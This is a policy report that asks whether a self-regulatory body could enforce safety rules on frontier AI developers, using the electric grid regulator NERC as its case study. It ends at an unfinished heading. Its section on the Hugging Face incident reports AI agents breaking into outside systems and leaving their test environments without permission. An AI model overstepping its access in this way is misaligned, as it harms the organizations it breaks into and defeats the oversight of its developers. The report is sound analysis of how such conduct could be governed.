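# Can an industry self-regulatory organization enforce safety standards for frontier AI developers? The North American power grid as a test case

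## What a self-regulatory organization is and what enforcement requires

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, made up of or funded by an industry, that writes rules for that industry and enforces them. American stockbrokers and the companies that run the high-voltage power grid each have one. In 2026 several proposals appeared for an SRO to set safety standards for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws and proposals define that group differently. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, suggests defining it by computing power, revenue and research spending, and expects perhaps a dozen firms to qualify.

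The term SRO covers bodies with very unequal powers, so a proposal for an AI SRO means little until its powers are clear.

### Persuasion, contract and law

The weakest arrangement is a voluntary association. Members share what they know and publish good practice, and a company that ignores it loses only standing among its peers. The Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies coordinate some of their risk management, works this way. Every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it in April 2026, according to Thomas, but it has no statutory authority, cannot make anyone join and has no agency above it. The grid's body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, called the North American Electric Reliability Council until 2007), was in the same position for almost forty years. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*,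 describe how that early system relied on peer pressure and the members' shared interest in keeping the power on.

Companies can go further and bind themselves by contract. Each signs an agreement to follow the rules, let inspectors in, and accept a fine or expulsion if it breaks them, and a court can enforce that agreement. The agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and often only while they choose to remain members. A firm that expects to lose from a rule can decline to join. Competitors who agree on how they will do business also risk violating antitrust law. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry created an SRO that has achieved a lot without a supervisor. However, Thomas points out that a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also closely monitors the industry. The SRO's record is therefore poor evidence of what private agreement achieves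 alone.

Congress requires every company in a defined class to obey a supervised SRO, and a government agency approves the SRO's rules and can review its penalties. The SRO does most of the technical work, on the theory that people from the industry understand it better than civil servants do, but the agency has final authority. That authority also matters constitutionally, because under the private nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give governmental power to a private body that no public authority controls.

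### The grid and the bodies that police it

The bulk power system consists of the power plants, high-voltage lines and control systems that produce electricity and carry it over long distances. It excludes local distribution (the lines on wooden poles that run to houses), which state commissions oversee. Nearly 3,500 utility organizations supply more than 334 million people through the combined network, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The network is divided into four "interconnections", which cover the east of the continent, the west, Texas and Québec. All the generators in an interconnection turn in step, and engineers treat it as a single machine.

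Two physical facts make the companies on one interconnection depend on each other. Large quantities of electricity are still hard to store economically, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Power also spreads over every path open to it, so companies can't simply send it down a chosen line. If a large generator in Kentucky suddenly fails, the frequency of the current dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators throughout the eastern interconnection raise their output to fill the gap.

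The system usually withstands such a loss. Operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the failure of the single most important generator or line not push the remaining equipment past its emergency limits. After a failure, they have at most 30 minutes to return the system to a state in which it could withstand another.

Failures are dangerous when they follow each other faster than that. The heat that current produces in a power line grows with the square of the current, so 20 percent more current produces 44 percent more heat. The hot metal expands and the line sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power shifts at once to other lines, which then heat up and sag too. Engineers call this a cascade. Overgrown trees in Ohio helped start the August 2003 cascade, which cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States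 and Canada.

A utility that spends less on tree trimming therefore keeps all the savings but bears only part of the risk. Neighbouring utilities bear the rest, even if they trim their own trees carefully.

NERC, a non-profit corporation, writes the rules meant to prevent this. These numbered rules, called reliability standards, bind American companies once FERC, the federal agency that supervises NERC, approves them. FERC certified NERC for the task in 2006, under a law that provides for only one such body. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but it can send a draft back or order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject. It also approves NERC's budget, which electricity customers ultimately fund through charges on the utilities that deliver their power.

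NERC delegates most auditing and enforcement to six Regional Entities, each responsible for one part of the continent, under agreements that FERC approves. The companies and public bodies that must follow the standards are called registered entities. NERC lists them by function, such as owning a power plant or operating transmission lines, and every standard names the functions it covers, so a company can look up which ones apply to it. The list includes city utilities, rural cooperatives and federal power agencies, many of which FERC does not otherwise regulate. First and Faugust report that the list usually has 1,200 to 1,400 names but recently grew to more than 1,800 after FERC pushed to register wind and solar plants. NERC also works in Canada and a small part of Mexico, where FERC has no authority and other governments decide which standards apply.

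### FINRA, and why the grid is the closer test

Most proposals for AI use a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is the SRO for US securities brokers. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA before it may trade, and more than 3,000 do, according to Thomas. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve the rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026, he modeled it on FINRA, and within days news broke that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'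 *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since drawn on FINRA to plan their own body, which would have no government oversight and whose enforcement powers are undecided, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

According to First and Faugust, NERC borrowed heavily from the SEC's system of SROs, to which FINRA now belongs, when it redesigned itself in the late 1990s for the binding powers it hoped to receive. NERC and FINRA differ mainly in the kind of harm they exist to prevent. FINRA's rules do extend to systemic risk, but much of its work concerns how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. Misconduct in these areas tends to leave transaction records and customers with a reason to complain. Thomas would have an AI SRO guard against help with biological or chemical weapons,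 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act on their own in harmful ways. He argues that such harms may be irreversible, so the rules have to work before they occur. Cascading blackouts resemble these harms more closely than broker misconduct does, because years can pass without one and then a single failure can affect millions of people. The enforcer therefore has to look for violations before they cause harm.

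The grid's history also allows a comparison of voluntary and binding rules within the same industry. The industry had voluntary rules from 1968 and binding ones from 2007, and the first binding standards were largely the old voluntary ones with legal force added. Such a comparison is hard to make in finance, where the SEC has worked through SROs since 1934.

The grid still differs from AI in some respects. It has more than a thousand registered entities, while AI might have a dozen. Grid engineers can also calculate how much power a given line will carry, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that there is no settled science of assessing AI models.

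### Five requirements, and a rule about trees

To enforce a safety rule, an SRO needs the power to bind the companies concerned, a rule that outsiders can check, a way to find breaches, a sanction that matters to the company, and someone who controls the enforcer. Three of these requirements correspond to questions the Council on Foreign Relations lists as unresolved for an AI regulator: how to measure danger in a model, whether access to models is guaranteed or left to the companies, and how to keep an industry-funded body independent.

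One of the simplest grid rules, NERC's *Transmission Vegetation Management* standard, involves all five. It keeps trees away from high-voltage lines. Lines hang lower as they carry more load, so they are more likely to touch trees when the grid is under strain, and each failure makes the next more likely. Lightning and stray vehicles also knock out lines, but no more often when the grid is under strain.

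Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2005, makes NERC's standards mandatory and covers all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. Membership in NERC is voluntary and free, but covered companies must follow its standards whether or not they join. The tree standard applies to owners of overhead lines that run at 200 kilovolts or more, and of certain lower-voltage lines whose loss could set off cascading outages, whether the land underneath is private, federal or tribal. A utility can argue against the rule while NERC is drafting it, but must comply afterwards.

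Before approving a standard, FERC considers, among other factors, whether it contains a clear and objective measure of compliance. The standard for vegetation near power lines, for example, sets a minimum distance between wire and vegetation, and a branch inside that distance is a breach even if it hasn't caused an outage. A rule that only required owners to keep trees "well clear" of the lines would be unworkable, because the utility and the auditor could disagree about what that meant. Owners must also inspect all of their covered lines at least once every calendar year, with no more than 18 months between inspections of the same stretch, and complete all of their annual trimming plan. They can prove they did so with dated work orders, invoices or inspection records.

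Even this rule leaves the owner some discretion. The owner writes its own trimming plan and may amend it during the year, as long as the changes let no vegetation inside the minimum distance. The standard also does not cover vegetation that falls onto lines from outside the strip of land set aside for them. In *Enforcement Explained*, Reisinger (2025), a lawyer at the Regional Entity ReliabilityFirst, counts about 28 outages a year from this cause. Congress chose to regulate the conduct that makes blackouts likely rather than forbid blackouts themselves, so a company can comply fully and still lose power, or break a rule for years without causing a blackout.

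Some breaches don't cause an outage, so enforcement also requires a way to find them. When a tree takes out a power line, the outage is hard to hide, and the line's owner must report such outages to its Regional Entity every quarter. But when a branch grows too close to a line without touching it, the breach goes unnoticed unless someone inspects the line. Regional Entities carry out audits and spot checks and follow up complaints, but they also depend on self-reports, in which a company notifies them that it may have broken a standard.

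Paper evidence also has limits. The causes Reisinger lists for recent violations include inspecting when foliage was not visible, inspecting from too far away, and miscalculating how far a line would sag. A company with any of these faults could still produce a dated inspection record every year. He reports that NERC and the Regional Entities settled eight violations of the clearance requirement between January 2020 and August 2025. The number could be this low because utilities trim well or because most encroachments go unnoticed.

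The average penalty for those violations was more than $200,000, the highest for any standard outside the group on cyber and physical security (CIP). NERC's guidelines allow up to $1,291,894 per violation per day. Whether a fine deters a company depends on its size, the odds of detection and how much the company saves by neglecting the work. If an owner thought it had a one-in-four chance of detection and cared only about money, a $200,000 fine would deter it no more than a guaranteed $50,000 fine. Repair orders, closer monitoring and bad publicity can add to the pressure. In other industries an SRO can go further, as FINRA does when it bars a broker from the trade.

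Control over the enforcer has to work in two directions, one of which is protecting utilities from unfair or arbitrary penalties. NERC must therefore file a Notice of Penalty with FERC whenever it or a Regional Entity imposes a penalty. The utility then has 30 days to ask for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. FERC may confirm the penalty, change it or set it aside. If neither the utility nor FERC acts, the penalty becomes final on the 31st day.

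The public also needs protection from an enforcer that is too lenient with an industry it knows well. Appeals by utilities don't provide this protection, because a utility won't appeal a decision for being too lenient. FERC can, however, investigate and penalize a line owner without waiting for NERC, and it can audit NERC and the Regional Entities. It can also withdraw NERC's certification, though it has described that step as a last resort.

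## What AI developers have promised and who can hold them to it

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The other commitments concerned labels for AI-made images and sound, public reports on what each model can do, research into harm to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

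The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the September commitments only to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. No one was assigned to check compliance. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the announcement, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

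### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each excerpted from the original text. One indicator is whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

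The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. This gap is hard to attribute to the Forum, because all six had also signed in the first round, and companies that were already more careful may have been more willing both to join the Forum and to sign early.

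Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the average can't be that high if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two points out of three.) Only Anthropic had published any sign of a program against insider threats. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent. This low score is more surprising, because companies have to publicize a reward for it to attract reports.

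A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and some had good reason not to describe their defenses against theft. High scores can also mislead. The average score for labeling AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, but half of the companies received the points without making any models that produce either. Meta's work with two child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms makes sexual exploitation of children harder to detect. Even a full score would not show that a company had changed its conduct because of the promise.

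The two scorers initially agreed on only 76 percent of their judgments, partly because the wording was vague. A company and an auditor with money at stake would probably agree no more often than two researchers with the same documents. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and that companies report publicly on what they did, for instance six months after signing.

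### Safety frameworks that their authors can rewrite

Safety frameworks are more specific than the 2023 commitments. In them, a frontier developer describes the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Companies at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish such frameworks, and several already had.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic gave an unusually firm guarantee that it would not go ahead with a more capable model unless it already had safeguards adequate to the danger. It withdrew that guarantee in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. It argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections carried on, those others would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks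 the whole industry should take. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's reason resembles the problem of a utility that trims its trees while its neighbor doesn't. A careful AI company may also lose customers and researchers to its rivals. A voluntary guarantee is therefore least dependable when a less careful competitor is catching up, which is also when the public would most want the company to keep it. This supports rules that bind every developer at once.

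### What the law already requires

California has given safety frameworks some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it.

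Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. However, the developer decides what the framework contains, and it can make a change like Anthropic's in February 2026 if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 sets no fixed minimum like the distance NERC's tree standard requires between branch and wire. It doesn't require outside audits either, so the state mostly learns of breaches from the companies themselves or from employees who come forward.

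New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements. The law also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience examining banks and insurers.

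The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state's law. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. Much of the information that the Act requires goes to regulators rather than the public.

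A code of practice published in July 2025 offers developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds the company.

The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines. On paper these powers meet most of the requirements for enforcement, and the Commission does not need an SRO to use them. As of December 2026 it had held them for only four months, so there is little record of their use.

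### Plans for a self-regulatory body

American proposals in 2026 took another direction. In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a policy paper on frontier AI, and Google called its version of an SRO "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis published an essay arguing that artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away and that the world was not ready for it (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). His proposed body, led by the United States, would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding so that the body could afford first-rate staff and the computing power for large-scale tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar body.

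The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order, but the draft stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while the Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both may be right, since their opposition could have cost the draft support among officials. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took any further part.

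Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. By then the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had accused the big American labs of forming a cartel.

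On 24 September the plan was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight but gave it up as a concession to politics.

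SAFA's four main tasks, according to 李, would be to support third-party tests of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, spell out what labs must do to fulfill their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had defined what would count as keeping the 2023 commitments, a gap the third task would address. Accrediting auditors matters too, because auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

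In September, the working group still had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would share the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. CAISI already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for the growing workload. Possible leaders for SAFA included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

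The reported plan also lacked two things an enforcer needs, the power to bind developers and a way to penalize them. The group did not expect Meta or most developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would decide which models were capable enough, but without a law it could not make their developers cooperate. SAFA's founders could agree by contract to delay any model that failed a test or to pay fines, but the September reports did not describe any such agreement. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern, and doubted that this one would solve the problem.

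### The Hugging Face incident

These talks were urgent largely because of a security failure at OpenAI. During a test, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. According to a New York Times investigation summarized in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier, and the company had ignored them. In emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

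Other companies had similar accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident.

These cases complicate the proposals for testing before release. Hassabis's body would examine a model before the public could use it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A safety rule that applied only once a company released a model would have come too late. An enforcer would need rules for the tests themselves, including how far to isolate test systems from the internet, and a way to learn of breaches inside the company. SB 53 and the EU's rules provide for incident reports, but only after harm has occurred.

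A court may be first to decide whether OpenAI is legally responsible for what its agents did. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action in San Francisco under a California law against unauthorized computer access. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. A lawsuit can compensate victims and may make other developers more careful, but someone has to know of the harm and be able to prove who caused it. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws applied.

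### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 commitments but did not sign this agreement.

The accord has four main clauses, which Mascellino sets out:

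- Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
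- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee all this, receive the reports of the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The measures create no legal duty for now, though according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

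The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, since it calls for an outside auditor and specifies who receives the auditor's findings. But the company hires the auditor, and the findings go to the company's board. A board can dismiss a chief executive, a serious sanction, but its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they have less reason to act when an unsafe decision is profitable and mainly endangers outsiders.

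The announcement came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, although the accord depends on external auditors doing so. He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could pursue bad actors. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers and might act on some broken public promises.

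The administration has since followed up by setting up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, chairs it. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

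Unlike most of the 2023 commitments, the promise to announce an auditor by 31 December can be checked by anyone. It is harder to tell whether the audit will mean much. Each company writes its own standards for the controls its auditors will assess, and has until a month after hiring them to do so. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the full definition of the "key areas" the controls must monitor was also still missing. And unless SAFA starts work before the end of the year, the companies will choose their first auditors before it can accredit any.

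### Routes through the SEC and Congress

The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed a different way to require audits. On 1 December it announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

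American stock exchanges are supervised SROs that write rules for the companies they list. The SEC reviews those rules, so this proposal would not need a new law or a new regulator. Its reach is limited, however, because the Long-Term Stock Exchange is small and a frontier developer can list its shares elsewhere or stay private. The proposal would matter far more if the large exchanges copied it or the SEC applied something similar to all of them.

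Congress could bind every developer, and in early December it had three serious bills before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe their common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have frontier models evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government prescribes:

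- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards before release and before the company used them internally, so it would reach some of the risks that rules about release miss. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.
- The MONITOR Act would require a license for each advanced model before release, and would rely on independent verification organizations for the tests. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already treats new models.
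- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organizations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Trump was still opposed to federal AI legislation at the end of September, so he could veto a bill that passes both chambers.

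| Instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | 16 companies, voluntarily | Nobody appointed; outside researchers use public documents | Bad publicity |
| Company safety frameworks, where no law applies | The company that wrote the framework | The company and any evaluators it invites | Bad publicity; the company can also change the framework |
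| California's SB 53 | Developers above a computing threshold, with most duties on those with revenue over $500 million | State authorities, from published documents, incident reports and employees' disclosures | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
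| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with further duties for the most capable | The European Commission's AI Office | Orders to correct, restrict or withdraw a model; fines |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | No announced penalty |
| SAFA (planned) | Membership undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders | Third-party testers and accredited auditors, possibly SAFA itself | Not set out in the September reports |
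| Long-Term Stock Exchange standards (proposed) | Companies listed on the exchange, if the SEC approves | An independent examiner, every year | An exchange can ultimately delist a company |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills (not passed) | Developers of advanced models | Government evaluators under SAFE AI; independent organizations under the other two | The government could block a dangerous model |

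## How grid reliability rules went from voluntary to binding

On 9 November 1965 a wrongly set relay, a device that disconnects a power line to protect it, cut off a heavily loaded line near Ontario. Its power moved to other lines, which failed in turn. Thirty million people in the northeastern United States and southeastern Ontario lost electricity, some of them for thirteen hours. In 1967 Congress considered a bill to create a national council on power coordination. The bill failed, but it prompted the utilities to set up their own council. NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology of its standards, dates the council's founding to 1 June 1968.

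The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, had recommended creating a body to share information and help regions settle problems between them. NERC did roughly that through nine regional organizations. A committee of utility staff, formed in 1962, wrote the voluntary operating guides and merged into NERC in 1980.

### Peer pressure among monopolies

NERC's early members had good reasons to cooperate. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (Abel, Parker and Stitt, 2005) describes an industry of about 200 utilities, each of which generated, transmitted and distributed power in its own territory. State franchises kept them from competing for customers, and the state commissions that set their prices generally let them recover the cost of maintenance. A utility therefore lost little by spending money on reliability or by telling a neighbor about a problem, and it might need that neighbor's help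 later.

NERC had no systematic program for measuring compliance until the end of the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how well companies followed the guides before then. FERC staff think the voluntary system was successful for many years, but it did not prevent large blackouts. In July 1977, lightning struck two lines on a single tower north of New York City, and nine million people lost power, some for 26 hours. Congress responded by authorizing the federal government to propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never used this authority.

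Federal laws of 1978 and 1992 then opened the industry to competition. Independent generators and power traders began to use lines that the old utilities had built mainly to serve their own territories, and a reliability rule could now make one company lose a sale and help another. When a line was close to overloading, grid operators could cancel some of the trades that used it, a procedure called transmission loading relief. In the Southeast, these cancellations rose by 354 percent between the summers of 1999 and 2000. Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliability compliance up in 2000, NERC says* (2001) reports that customers often had to pay for the canceled transmission anyway, and that NERC was looking into whether the cancellations were fair. A trader who lost a sale this way had reason to wonder whether the line had really been close to overloading.

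In 1992 NERC's board stated for the first time that compliance with its rules should be mandatory. Frontier AI developers have competed from the start, so they never had the conditions that supported peer pressure on the grid.

### The western blackouts and a contract with fines

On 2 July 1996 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree and shut down. A relay wrongly disconnected a parallel line, and two million people in the American West, Canada and Mexico lost power. Similar conditions returned the next day, but when the voltage began to collapse, an operator cut off customers around Boise to keep the wider system intact. On 10 August so much power flowed south to the hot Southwest that lines sagged into untrimmed trees, and 7.5 million people lost power, some for nine hours.

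The western utilities acted before Congress did. Their regional body, the Western Systems Coordinating Council, had 107 members but could not compel them to follow its rules. It told the Department of Justice that it could no longer rely on voluntary rules because competition was eroding its members' common interests. It proposed the Reliability Management System, in which companies would sign contracts agreeing to pay fines if they broke the rules.

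Each transmission operator that joined signed a contract with the council. The operator then had to write the same rules into its agreement with any new power plant connecting to its lines, and to try in good faith to add them to existing agreements. This extended the scheme to generators that might never have joined on their own.

The council planned to introduce 17 rules in three phases. In the first phase, companies had to hold spare generating capacity, match generation to demand, keep power flows within the limits of the lines, and keep automatic voltage equipment running. A first minor breach brought only a letter, while repeated or more serious breaches brought fines of $1,000 to $10,000 or 0.1 to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, whichever was greater. A company could appeal to a committee with one member from each of seven groups, including regulators and independent generators, then to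 outside dispute resolution, and finally to FERC or a court.

Even this private scheme needed the government's cooperation. FERC approved it as an experiment. The Justice Department said it did not currently intend to bring an antitrust case, because the council had assured it that the process was open to all, represented every part of the industry and allowed outside review. SAFA's founders may want a similar letter from the department, since a rival has already accused them of forming a cartel.

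The scheme was a contract, so companies that stayed out faced no sanctions, and those that signed could leave. The Western Systems Coordinating Council's *Reliability Management System Agreement* (1999) with Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, let the utility withdraw for any reason on a year's notice. The utility could leave on 15 days' notice if a new council rule would hurt it, as long as it acted soon after FERC accepted the rule. The council could ask a court to make the utility pay its fines, but it could not claim damages, and people who lost power because of a breach had no rights under the contract. The council relied on the companies' own data to find breaches.

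If SAFA copied these terms, a developer could leave just as a stricter rule was about to affect it.

The western rules outlasted the contracts. FERC's *Order Approving Regional Reliability Standards for the Western Interconnection and Directing Modifications* (2007) turned eight of them into binding standards for the American part of the western grid. Some companies had already been working under them for years.

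### A draft law that did not pass

In 1997, two panels, one convened by the Energy Department and the other by NERC, concluded that voluntary rules would not work in a competitive industry. Both recommended an independent self-regulatory organization with power to enforce its standards, which they thought would require a federal law. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1997) develops the Energy Department panel's proposal that Congress clarify FERC's authority to approve and oversee such a body.

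By July 1998, NERC's board had draft legislation to consider. The industry disagreed about how the regions would carry out the rules and how the states and the federal government should share oversight, so NERC, its members and the Energy Department merged several drafts into one. The board approved the merged draft on 1 February 1999. Much of the industry was now asking Congress to regulate it. According to First and Faugust, the draft's supporters included associations of private, public and cooperative utilities, independent generators, large industrial customers and Canadian power companies, as well as Enron.

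Three bills introduced in 1999 included most of this text, and none became law. They probably failed because they also tried to restructure the electricity industry, which was far more controversial than reliability. As late as February 2005, Abel and colleagues discussed mandatory standards as one of several proposals before Congress, alongside changes to the rules on where companies could build power lines and who could own utilities.

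While it waited, NERC ran a trial compliance program. In 2000 it assessed the industry on 57 measures, recorded 681 violations and calculated simulated fines for them. It put compliance at about 90 percent, but that figure is weak evidence because the program had received 3,208 self-certifications and carried out only 319 audits. NERC also acknowledged that some companies could avoid the program, as the Oil & Gas Journal reported, and that simulated fines made it hard to judge whether real ones would be large enough.

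### 14 August 2003

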